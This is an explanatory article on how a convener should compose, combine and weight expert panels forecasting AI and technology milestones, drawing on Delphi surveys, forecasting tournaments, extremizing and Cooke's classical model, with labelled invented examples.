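A convener may have to choose between people who forecast well but think alike and people who forecast less well but make more varied mistakes. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* (Lamberson and Page, 2012) analyses this choice mathematically. It divides forecasters into types. Members of a type are equally accurate, and their errors are more correlated with one another than with those of other types. The most accurate type should make up most of a small group, but a large group should consist mostly of the type whose members' errors are least correlated with one another, even if those members are individually less accurate.

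An invented example shows why panel size matters. A typical member of field A is off by 20 percentage points, and the correlation between members' errors is 0.6. A typical member of field B is off by about 28 points, but the correlation between members' errors is only 0.15. The correlation between the errors of members from different fields is 0.07. The table gives the typical error of the panel's mean in percentage points.

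| Panel's make-up | 3 panellists | 12 panellists |
|---|---|---|
| All from field A | 17.1 | 15.9 |
| Two-thirds from A | 15.8 | 12.9 |
| One-third from A | 16.3 | 11.8 |
| All from field B | 18.6 | 13.3 |

The best three-person panel has two people from the more accurate field, but the best twelve-person panel has eight from the less accurate one, field B. Each person's own error matters a lot on the smaller panel, which has only three pairs of members. The larger panel has 66 pairs, and the errors that members share account for most of its total error. In this example, the majority should switch to field B once the panel has five members, so a Delphi panel of ordinary size may already be large enough to need a majority from the less accurate field.

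*The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds* reaches a compatible result for large groups whose members may also be biased. Diversity and individual accuracy trade off linearly in the choice of the best group, so a fixed amount of extra diversity can make up for a fixed loss of accuracy. In practice, diversity may also trade off against panel size, according to a study of the panels that forecast revenue for American states, summarised on the website of the *American Journal of Political Science* (AJPS, 2014).

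To use these models, a convener would have to know how accurate each field is on distant milestones and how its members' errors correlate, and few do. But the estimates don't need to be very precise. In the example, any twelve-person panel with three to six members from field A has a typical error within about 0.2 points of the best panel's. Finely tuned weights may not be worth estimating from past forecasts either, since Elliott and Liao (2025) note that simple averages often beat them. The models are most useful as a warning against filling a twelve-person panel entirely from the field with the best record.

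### When to push the answer away from 50%

Some forecasters extremize the combined probability, which means moving it further from 50%, on the grounds that the panel as a whole knows more than any of its members. A common method is to raise the combined odds to a power, a. For example, a combined probability of 60% has odds of 1.5. If a = 2, the new odds are 1.5² = 2.25, which is a probability of 69%.

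*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2016) uses two coins to show when this makes sense. A basket holds a fair coin and a coin with two heads. Someone picks one at random and flips it, and it lands heads. The two-headed coin is twice as likely as the fair one to land heads, so anyone who saw the flip should believe there is a two-in-three chance that it is the two-headed coin.

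Now suppose two people both say two in three. If they watched the same flip, there has been only one head, and the combined answer should still be two in three. If they watched separate flips of the coin, there have been two heads. Each head doubles the odds, so the odds are 4 to 1 and the combined answer should be four in five. Averaging gives two in three in both cases. Because the two forecasts are also the same in both cases, nobody can tell whether to extremize without knowing what each person saw.

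There is good evidence that extremizing has worked on some questions. Baron and colleagues used forecasts from a tournament with nearly 2,000 participants in its first year. The forecasts were about international events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. They looked for the value of *a* that gave the best Brier score across 80 questions with two possible answers.

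| Forecasters and method | Best value of a | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Self-rated experts, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Others, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Others, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The median needed less adjustment than the mean, which fits the idea that random errors pull the mean towards 50%. Baron and colleagues think the median still needed some adjustment because forecasters know they are missing information and moderate their answers. The experts' forecasts needed less adjustment than the others', presumably because the experts thought they were missing less. These improvements are somewhat overstated, since Baron and colleagues chose each value of a to suit the same questions they scored it on. They have also found cases where the best value was below 1, which makes the combined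 probability more moderate. This was probably because those forecasters had been much too confident.

Extremizing worsens the effect of the seat split in the invented panels. With a = 2.43, the eight-to-four panel's mean falls from 33.3% to 15.7%, which is lower than any panelist's estimate. The four-to-eight panel's mean falls from 46.7% to 42.0%. The gap between the panels doubles, from 13 percentage points to 26.

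A combined probability outside the range of the panel's answers can be right when panellists hold separate evidence that points the same way. In the coin example, the combined answer of four in five is higher than either person's own. The machine learning and safety researchers may not have separate evidence. If they have read the same papers and disagree about what the papers imply, combining their answers adds no new evidence, and their disagreement is a reason for less confidence.

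Even when experts have separate evidence, the direction in which the combined probability moves depends on the probability they started from. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) argue in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* that a forecast is extreme when it is far from the base rate, and that 50% has no special status. It rains in Phoenix, Arizona, on about 10% of days, so a 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% one, although it is closer to 50%.

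The combined probability of a milestone depends heavily on what the experts would have said before seeing their evidence, which most conveners never ask about. Suppose a machine learning researcher says 20%, a safety researcher says 60%, and their evidence is separate. If both would have started at 50%, the first person's evidence multiplied the odds by 0.25 and the second's by 1.5. Together they give odds of 1 × 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, or 27%. If both would have started at 10%, because few comparable milestones have arrived on time, the starting odds were 1 to 9. The first person's evidence then multiplied them by 2.25 and the second's by 13.5, which gives combined odds of 3.375, or 77%.

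Shared information further weakens the case for extremizing. If the panellists all know something that the convener doesn't, each answer reflects it, and a convener who treats the answers as separate evidence counts it several times. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that this reduces how much the convener should extremize, and can even mean that the combined forecast should be closer to the base rate than the average is. They add that experts often have similar training or use similar models. In a Delphi study, the panellists also read one another's reasons between rounds, so extremizing the final answers is harder to defend than extremizing the first ones.

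Satopää and colleagues prove that moving the combined probability slightly away from 50%, called extremizing, is more likely to help than to harm if forecasters don't all have the same amount of information. But their proof assumes that every forecaster is calibrated and that the event has a prior probability of 50%. A persistent gap between two fields means at least one of them isn't calibrated. If safety researchers average 60% across a long list of milestones and machine learning researchers average 20% across the same list, the share of milestones that happen can't match both averages. Extremizing won't correct this error and may enlarge it.

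The convener also has to choose the extremizing factor, *a*. A forum post, *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, cites this freedom as a reason to be sceptical of extremizing. On the eight-to-four panel, a geometric mean of odds of 31.2% becomes 23.4% with *a* = 1.5 and 12.2% with *a* = 2.5. A convener who chooses *a* after seeing the answers can get almost any figure below 31%. It is better to set *a* in advance from seed questions about the same technology, and not to extremize if there are too few of them. Baron and colleagues also suggest asking people how likely they would be to be right if they had all the available information. On a milestone panel, the answers might at least show whether people think they are missing much information.

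### What to report

A reader can't recover any of this from a single combined probability, so the convener should publish each field's result beside it. For the invented panel, two sentences are enough: "Eight machine learning researchers gave 20% and four safety researchers gave 60%. The mean was 33%, and would have been 40% with equal numbers from each field and 47% with the numbers reversed." Baret and colleagues allow for something similar, saying that a summary should give a single estimate, or perhaps two or three if there are distinct schools of thought.

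The usual Delphi summary, a median and the range of the middle half, can hide a minority. If ten panellists say 20% and two say 60%, the median is 20% and the middle half runs from 20% to 20%, so the panel appears unanimous. With a small panel, the convener can list every probability along with the panellist's field. If the field labels might identify someone, a chart without them still shows whether the forecasts have two peaks.

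Larger panels need a more compact format. Murphy and colleagues publish the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of their experts' forecasts, and warn that these are not confidence intervals. The percentiles show how widely the forecasts vary, which the median alone doesn't. When the experts forecast what share of sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040 would come from AI-discovered ones, a quarter of them said more than half and another quarter said less than 10%. For some questions, Murphy and colleagues also publish the full distribution of outcomes that the average expert expects.

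The convener can recalculate the mean for other splits of seats from the field averages alone. Moving a share of the seats from one field to the other changes the mean by that share multiplied by the gap between the two fields' averages. Reversing the eight-to-four split moves a third of the seats, which changes the mean by about 13 points if the gap is 40 points, and by about three if the gap is 10, which is probably more typical of capability milestones. The convener should choose the alternative splits before seeing any answers, and include every split that a reasonable critic might have preferred.

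Readers can use these recalculations to check whether the panel's composition would change their decision. A ministry might plan to start preparing for the milestone if its probability is at least 35%. It would wait if it saw only the eight-to-four panel's mean but start preparing if it saw only the six-to-six panel's, so it needs to look into why the fields disagree before it decides. If its threshold were 25%, the mean would lead to the same decision under all three splits.

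## Whose forecasts of technology milestones have been more accurate?

Giving two fields equal weight is easiest to defend when neither has the better record, so a convener should check whether one does, though there is little evidence to consult. Japanese researchers have checked thousands of long-range technology forecasts, but mostly to see which came true, not which forecasters were right. The Forecasting Research Institute has compared groups of forecasters, but only on 38 short-range questions from its 2022 tournament. On four of those questions, which were about AI, domain experts did better than superforecasters, though both groups greatly underestimated progress.

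### Half a century of Japanese forecasts

Japan has run a national Delphi survey on technology roughly every five years since 1971. In each of the first five, between 1,300 and 2,500 people forecast dates, up to about thirty years ahead, for hundreds of topics such as an HIV vaccine. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that about 70% of the topics in those five surveys had at least partly come true by the end of 2009.

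Much of that 70% depends on the word "partly". Expert panels working on the ninth survey graded each topic as fully realised, partly realised or not realised. They used the middle grade when only some of the description had happened, and also when the topic had come true on one reading of the words but not on another. Yokoo's Japanese original (2010) adds that the panels settled the grades by consensus. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the grades about twenty years after each survey:

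| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third (1982) | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The later surveys covered harder topics, so the fall from 28% to 10% doesn't mean that the forecasters got worse. Respondents to the first survey expected 24% of its topics to be realized relatively soon, but by the fifth survey that share was under 2%.

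A realisation rate doesn't measure accuracy either. The graders didn't compare the forecast year with the actual year, because they often couldn't say when something had happened. In 2009, a topic that respondents had expected in 1980 and that arrived in 2005 would count as a success, while one they expected in 2015 would count as a failure, even if it later arrived on time.

Respondents were sometimes too cautious. At the twenty-year checks, 20–30% of the topics forecast for a later date had already happened at least partly. In the fifth survey, respondents forecast 46 life science topics for 2010 or later, and the graders found that 29 of them had happened by the end of 2009. Energy and space also had many topics forecast for 2010 or later, but only one or two had happened early.

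But some topics may seem to have arrived early partly because the graders were lenient. One of these topics was AI that mimics the thought process in the brain, which respondents expected in 2017 and the graders called partly realised in 2009. A stricter grader might say it still hadn't happened by 2017, which would make the same forecast too optimistic instead of too cautious. Open Philanthropy describes this problem as a common obstacle to checking old long-range forecasts, many of which are too imprecise to score.

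A nearly correct date may have been luck. In 1971, respondents expected animals to be cloned from body cells by 2000, and scientists announced Dolly the sheep in 1997. Respondents to the sixth survey, which went out just before that announcement, knew more about biology but didn't expect livestock to be cloned from body cells until 2015. Yokoo thinks the median hid a far-sighted minority in cases like this.

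The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) describes a more careful check of 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys. Researchers first looked for evidence such as press releases and news articles. They then sent the doubtful topics to a network of experts, and people with experience of the surveys made the final decisions. Again, about 70% of the topics were judged at least partly realised. This makes it seem less likely that the earlier figure came from one lenient set of graders, though the middle grade, partial realisation, still covers a wide range of outcomes.

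### Building something and getting people to use it

Some of the Japanese topics were about showing that something could be done, and others were about its practical or widespread use. Practical use can lag far behind a demonstration, as solar cells show. In 1971, respondents expected materials that convert more than 20% of sunlight into electricity by 1984, and the graders counted this as realised. In 1987, respondents expected large, practical cells of amorphous silicon with the same efficiency by 1998, and in 1992 they expected them by 2004. Neither of these later forecasts had come true by 2009.

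Widespread use is also harder to grade. The Institute for Future Engineering notes that it depends on social conditions, and that graders often chose "partly realised" for such topics. Cost was a common reason that topics in energy, transport and construction went unrealised. In communications, about 30% of the unrealised topics in the fourth and fifth surveys failed because another technology took their place. In 1992, for example, respondents expected an international network of digital telephone lines by 2004, but people adopted the internet instead. A specialist in digital telephone lines could have been right about the technical details and still not have foreseen the switch to the internet.

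### Did it matter which experts Japan asked?

The organisers put a few topics to respondents in both medicine and life science, which allows a small test of whether the choice of panel affects the forecast. In 1982, one field's respondents expected effective measures against the spread of cancer within the body by 1999, and the other's by 2003. In the next two surveys, the two fields' forecasts were again three or four years apart. By 2009 nobody had developed such a method, and respondents to the ninth survey expected a drug for this in 2023, so the difference between the fields was small compared with the error they shared.

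Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997), in *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology as Influenced by the Expertise*, studied the mix of specialists and less expert respondents in the fifth survey and concluded that expert-only groups would make the survey more reliable. Most of the survey's topics still lay in the future in 1997, so "reliable" can't mean that the experts' dates had proved more accurate. Tichy found that top self-rated experts tend to be too optimistic, which is a reason not to assume that their dates are more accurate.

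*Long range subjective probability* (2016) uses Tetlock's older collection of forecasts to compare specialists and generalists on long-range questions in world politics. The questions cover changes in national borders and in which countries have nuclear weapons, subjects chosen to give forecasters a fair chance because they move slowly and have known causes. Over periods of up to 25 years, specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on borders. Getting nuclear weapons is partly a technical milestone, so this is some evidence that specialist knowledge can help over decades. But the result may not carry over to AI, which has not been slow-moving.

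The best-known historical comparison of AI predictions found no advantage for experts. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to the 1950s. The experts' predictions were much like everyone else's, and both resembled predictions that had already failed. Many put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, much as Japan's respondents repeatedly predicted that a way to stop cancer spreading was still 15 to 20 years off.

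Armstrong and Sotala couldn't tell whose forecasts were most accurate, because human-level AI hadn't arrived. The predictions they collected were public statements, often from people who wanted attention for their views. These predictions are a good reason not to trust a twentieth-century forecast just because it came from an "AI expert", but they are weak evidence about researchers who forecast specific milestones today.

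### The first 38 results from the tournament

The 2022 tournament gives a more direct comparison, because experts and superforecasters answered the same precisely worded questions. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

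| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave the actual results about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but they still gave each of the four less than a 50% chance. Replacing every superforecaster with an expert would have improved a convener's forecast of these results without making it good.

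Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

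The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The experts on the two subjects were different people, so this doesn't show a bias in one group, but it fits Tichy's finding.

The difference may also come from the kind of question. The AI questions were about capabilities, which a company could demonstrate by running a system on a test, while the hydrogen and carbon capture questions depended on someone building plants and bringing costs down. A group that forecasts test scores well could therefore be too optimistic about how many hospitals or taxi companies will use AI, and the tournament's AI results can't show whether it is.

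Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own subjects were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations and wasn't statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Knowledge, practice or both clearly helped, but the score doesn't show that either helped more than the other.

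Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups. For short-range questions like these, a convener would gain more from combining a reasonable number of forecasts than from finding the right group.

Individual forecasters also did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Even the combined forecasts were no better than the trend rule. This is partly because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and such rules tend to be accurate on those questions.

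Forecasts of harm are especially hard to judge when the events are unlikely. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a hundred unrelated disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance. The first expects one disaster and the second expects a tenth of one. If none happens, both will have excellent scores, and readers will have very little basis for believing one over the other. The tournament's resolved questions included some on nuclear and biological weapons, but a few years without a catastrophe can't show whether the experts or the superforecasters gave more accurate probabilities of one.

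### AI forecasts that events have overtaken

Forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel are more recent, and some already look too low. In late 2025, its members forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, about five years earlier than the panel expected. Because the question counts the best result, the answer for 2026 will be at least 33%.

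The score is less precise than it looks, because the set had only 15 problems, each worth almost seven points. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the median forecast for 2026 amounted to about two. A reader commented under the post that four earlier models had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them. By that count, the best systems together went from three problems to five, a smaller jump than from one to five. The test's problems also change over time, and a later set could be harder, but the median expert's forecast for 2026 was still plainly too low.

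Murphy and colleagues asked experts and members of the public to forecast the best score by 2030 on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. These tiers resemble problems that a doctoral student might spend several days on. The median forecast was 75% among experts and 50% among the public. About 23% of the experts expected at least 90%.

The most striking recent result is on Tier 4, a harder set of problems than the one in the panel's question, so it doesn't settle that question. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on Tier 4, compared with a best score of about 5% when the tier was launched in July 2025. The problems also changed after the panel made its forecasts. In June 2026 Epoch AI, which runs the test, published a corrected Tier 4 of 43 problems, in an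 update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

Even so, a system that solves nearly all the hardest problems would probably solve more than three-quarters of the easier ones. So the median forecast for 2030 was very likely too low, and the quarter or so of experts who expected at least 90% were probably closer. To score the forecast properly, the convener would need a result on the first three tiers and a rule for handling the corrected problems.

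In adoption forecasts, even the estimate of current use can be revised. Murphy and colleagues told panellists that generative AI assisted with 2% of American work hours, and the median expert expected 18% by 2030. A later version of the study that produced the 2% figure gave a range of 1.6–6.6% for November 2024, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The 18% forecast is a ninefold increase from the old figure but only about a fourfold increase from the new midpoint. If the measured share turns out to be 18%, some panellists may have reached the right forecast by expecting rapid growth from a figure that was too low.

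### Asking biologists about an AI test

Specialists can misjudge when a milestone will arrive if it depends on a field outside their expertise. In a 2025 study of biological risk from AI, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists in biology and biosecurity, along with superforecasters, when AI would match a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory problem-solving. Both groups' median answers were 2030 or later. Testing then indicated that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already reached that level.

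The biologists could judge how hard the questions were for a virologist. But the date depended on how fast AI systems were improving at written tests, which biologists have no special insight into. People who evaluate AI systems might have known how close the latest models were, or could at least have run one on some sample questions. A convener should include such people as well as experts in the test's subject, and give all panellists the latest scores before the first round.

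### Did the fastest forecasters do better?

None of these results shows that one field within AI has the best record. The median forecasts of the four expert groups in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel were so similar that they can't have differed much in accuracy. Safety researchers might have been more or less accurate than their colleagues, but the panel doesn't separate the two.

Forecasts differ much more within groups than between them. On LiveCodeBench Pro, the top quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, nearly double the median expert's forecast. If scores keep rising, these superforecasters will be more accurate than most experts, although superforecasters as a group have usually expected slightly less AI progress than experts have. The Forecasting Research Institute says it wants to identify the people who were most accurate on such questions and see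 what they believe about other questions.

Choosing experts by their past accuracy is worthwhile, but it can mislead. After a period of fast progress, the people who expected the most progress will have the best scores, whether they understood the technology or expected fast progress in everything. On hydrogen and carbon capture, choosing the most optimistic people would have produced some of the worst forecasts.

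A convener could tell these people apart by comparing each panellist's forecasts with a simple trend line on every question. A panellist who always forecasts above the trend will beat it whenever progress speeds up, but one who forecasts above it when progress speeds up and below it when progress slows must know something more useful. For this comparison, the seed questions would need to cover test scores and also measures on which progress might disappoint, such as the cost of running a system or the number of firms that pay for it.

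### From next year's test scores to 2040

The tournament came close to testing whether a convener should trust the best short-range forecasters on distant milestones. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate participants didn't share a distinctive view of long-term risk that others could adopt.

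Short-range accuracy may still be useful despite this result. With so few questions, luck affects everyone's score, which would hide a real link between accuracy and worry about AI. And if accurate people had turned out to be less worried, their view of the next century could still have been wrong, because the comparison measured agreement between two sets of forecasts and only the short-range set has been checked against events.

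The four AI results also provide less evidence than four independent tests would, because the same improvement in language models probably explains all of them. The experts' probabilities for these results were between 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, multiplying the ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. If they share a cause, they amount to little more than one test, and the experts' advantage is perhaps 3 to 1.

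A forecaster can do better than another on several related milestones by luck. In an invented example, two panellists know nothing about AI. Fay gives every milestone a 70% chance and Sol gives every milestone 30%. If four milestones were as independent as coin tosses, Fay would beat Sol on all four only once in 16 tries, so that result would be quite impressive. If a single unknown, the general pace of AI, decides all four, she will beat Sol on all four half the time.

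Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts of AI as a whole have also moved together, with expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all shifting towards earlier dates. In the surveys of AI authors, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task came forward by 13 years between two editions a year apart. Sarma and colleagues reasonably see the agreement between methods as a stronger signal than any one of them. The shared shift also suggests that many forecasters had been making the same mistake, and they could now be making the opposite one.

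A long-range forecast may also depend on different things. Next year's score depends largely on systems that companies are already building, so someone who has good contacts or regularly reads technical reports has an advantage. A milestone in 2040 may depend on whether investment continues, or on a method that nobody has invented. A good short-range record suggests that someone is careful with probabilities and keeps up with the evidence, which should help somewhat on any question, but it doesn't show that the person knows how long the current pace will last.

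The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030, eight years after the forecasts were made. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Domain experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters gave it 1%. If he has, the experts will look much better, though both groups will have been badly wrong. If he hasn't, their squared errors will be 0.008 and 0.0001, a difference too small to distinguish the groups much.

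## Should some panellists count for more than others?

Delphi conveners usually count every panellist equally. Khodyakov and colleagues describe the method as giving people from different groups "an equal voice", and Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, advise conveners to weight all final estimates equally. But Rowe and Wright accept that unequal weights would make sense if the convener knew which panellists were best at the task. To find out, a convener can ask panellists how much they know, or test them on questions with known answers.

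### Asking panellists how much they know

Weighting by self-rating is almost as old as the published Delphi method. In *Improving the Reliability of Estimates Obtained from a Consensus of Experts*, Brown and Helmer-Hirschberg (1964) describe an experiment in which they used panellists' ratings of their own competence to compute a consensus. In RAND's *The Delphi Method, III* (1969), Dalkey, Brown and Cochran examined whether a convener could use self-ratings to pick out a more accurate subgroup.

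The RAND experiments were encouraging. CCBS's *Group Judgment Technology*, a later summary from a project that Dalkey led, reports that choosing subgroups by self-rating improved accuracy much more than replacing face-to-face discussion with anonymous feedback did. Individuals' self-ratings correlated only weakly with their accuracy, though the correlation was statistically significant. Both findings can hold because averaging a subgroup's answers cancels much of the individual error, which makes a slight advantage easier to see.

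Dietz (1987), however, found no relationship between self-ratings and measured expertise. Rowe and Wright list three other studies with the same result and two in which self-ratings seemed to have some validity.

Part of the explanation may be that some of the RAND evidence compares questions rather than people. Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, asked 151 students to forecast events up to about six months ahead and to rate themselves on each question. The correlation between a group's average self-rating and its error was −0.60, compared with −0.46 for general-knowledge questions in earlier experiments. Groups tended to be more accurate on questions their members felt better informed about. But if all twelve members of a panel rate themselves 4 out of 5 on AI test scores and 2 on regulation, the convener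 has a reason to trust the test-score forecast more, but no reason to give any member more weight on either question.

The range of knowledge in the group probably matters too. Students may know a lot about one question and nothing about another, so their self-ratings can reflect real differences in knowledge. Screening panellists for expertise removes most of the people who know nothing, so the remaining differences in self-ratings may mostly reflect modesty.

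Modesty could also differ between fields. In the invented eight-to-four panel, suppose the machine learning researchers, who say 20%, rate their knowledge 3 out of 5, and the safety researchers, who say 60%, rate theirs 5. Weighting by self-rating gives:

(8 × 3 × 20% + 4 × 5 × 60%) ÷ (8 × 3 + 4 × 5) = 38.2%

The equally weighted mean is 33.3%. Weighting by self-rating gives the safety researchers 45% of the influence with a third of the seats, and the convener can't tell whether they know more or are just more confident. It is safer to use self-ratings to identify which questions the panel finds hard.

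### Cooke's classical model, step by step

Roger Cooke's classical model weights experts by their performance on a test. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reviews 33 studies that used the model, each with 4–21 experts and 7–17 test ("seed") questions.

For each question, a panellist typically gives three figures: a low one with a 5% chance that the truth is below it, a median, and a high one with a 5% chance that the truth is above it. For a milestone, the figures can be years. The convener fits a distribution to them and uses it to calculate the probability that the milestone arrives by the stated date.

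The calibration score measures whether the panellist's ranges contain the truth as often as they should. The three figures create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. In an invented test with ten seed questions, Mia's intervals contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of them. The convener first measures how far these shares are from the expected ones:

Σ observed share × ln(observed share ÷ expected share) = 0.044

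Multiplying this by twice the number of questions gives 0.89. A standard statistical table (chi-square with three degrees of freedom) shows that a perfectly calibrated panellist would get a figure at least this high about 83% of the time, so Mia's score is 0.83. A panellist whose ranges miss the truth too often gets a score near zero.

Anyone can avoid misses by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which rewards narrow ones. It uses a similar sum, comparing the probability in each interval with the share of the scale that the interval covers. On a test scored from 0 to 100, Mia's typical range is 40 to 80, with a median of 60. Her four intervals cover 40%, 20%, 20% and 20% of the scale, which gives an information score of 0.56. Noor's range of 50 to 70 gives 1.15, and Omar's range of 55 to 65 gives 1.76.

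The convener multiplies the two scores. For simplicity, the table assumes that each panellist's average information score equals the one from this typical range.

| Panellist | True answers in each interval | Calibration | Information | Product | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.461 | 80% |
| Noor | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.116 | 20% |
| Omar | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0% |

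Omar gets no weight because his calibration score is below the model's cut-off. Panellists at or above the cut-off get weights proportional to their products. The convener sets the cut-off by trying the possible values and keeping the one that gives the weighted panel the best combined score on the seed questions. In this example, the cut-off is 0.05. It also gives panellists a long-run incentive to state their real beliefs, because they can't make up for terrible calibration with very narrow ranges.

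If Mia, Noor and Omar put the probability of a milestone at 30%, 50% and 70%, the forecast is 50% with equal weights and 34% with unequal weights. But the unequal weights depend partly on luck. If one true answer in Mia's third interval had fallen below her low figure, her calibration score would have dropped to 0.31 and her weight to 60%, and the weighted forecast would have risen to 38%.

Most studies use a version in which the information score, and therefore the weight, changes from question to question. A panellist who knows little about chips can give a wide range on a chip question and count for less there. This works like a self-rating, except that the calibration score penalises people who pretend to know more than they do.

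### Performance weights on new questions

Performance weights scored better than equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies, but that comparison favours them because the same seed questions were used to set the weights and to judge them. For a fairer test, Colson and Cooke set the weights using about 80% of each study's seed questions, scored the forecasts on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights still scored better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand tries if the two methods were equally good.

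In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42. To test whether experts' scores differ only by chance, they also shuffled the answers among the members of each panel. Shuffling almost never produced differences between panellists as large as the real ones, so some experts seem to be persistently better than others at these questions.

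The weighted forecasts did better because they were more precise. On the held-back questions, their average calibration score was 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights. Both are close to the 0.5 that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average, but the weighted forecasts had noticeably narrower ranges. For a milestone, a narrower range of years usually moves the probability for a given date closer to 0% or 100%. This improves the forecast if the panellists with the most weight understand the subject, but makes it worse if they share a mistake.

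The benefit was also larger when the panel had one very good expert. When the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, the combined score with performance weights was typically about 2.1 times the score with equal weights, but only 1.2 times when it was lower. Such experts can be hard to find. Colson and Cooke (2018) report in *Expert elicitation* that fewer than a third of the experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate.

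Earlier tests were less favourable. Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in nine of 14 older studies, too few to rule out chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but no significant one across 40. These researchers removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and then forecast the missing answer. Colson and Cooke object that this method is biased against performance weights. If a panellist did badly on only one question, removing that question raises the panellist's weight just when the panel has to forecast its answer. They also found large differences between Lin and Cheng's scores and those from the standard software.

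The objection to the older tests is sound, but Cooke created the model and co-wrote both newer reviews, so an independent replication would be more convincing. The newer tests also score experts on questions of the same kind as those used to set the weights. They show that a person who does well on some questions about food poisoning tends to do well on others, but they don't show that the skill carries over to distant milestones.

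A good part of the gain in these studies comes from combining the experts' distributions instead of averaging their medians, which doesn't require performance weights. When Cooke and colleagues compared single-number forecasts, the average of the experts' medians typically missed the truth by 1.65 times as much as the performance-weighted forecast and 1.46 times as much as the median of the equally weighted combined distribution. The equally weighted combination therefore missed by only about 13% more than the performance-weighted forecast (1.65 ÷ 1.46 ≈ 1.13).

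To combine distributions correctly, the convener averages the probabilities for each year, not the ends of the ranges. If one panellist expects a milestone between 2030 and 2032 and another between 2040 and 2042, averaging the ends gives 2035 to 2037, a period in which neither expects it. Averaging the probabilities keeps both periods. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, while the true number was 200. The median of their combined distributions was quite close to 200, even though the experts were weighted equally.

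### Keeping only the best panellists

A convener can also use the test to choose a smaller group and give its members equal weight. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014), in *The Wisdom of Select Crowds*, proposed ranking people by a sign of ability, such as their accuracy on several recent questions, and averaging the answers of the top five. They tested this with simulations and 90 existing data sets. Averaging everyone did badly in some conditions and relying on the best individual did badly in others, while groups of five did well across a wide range of conditions.

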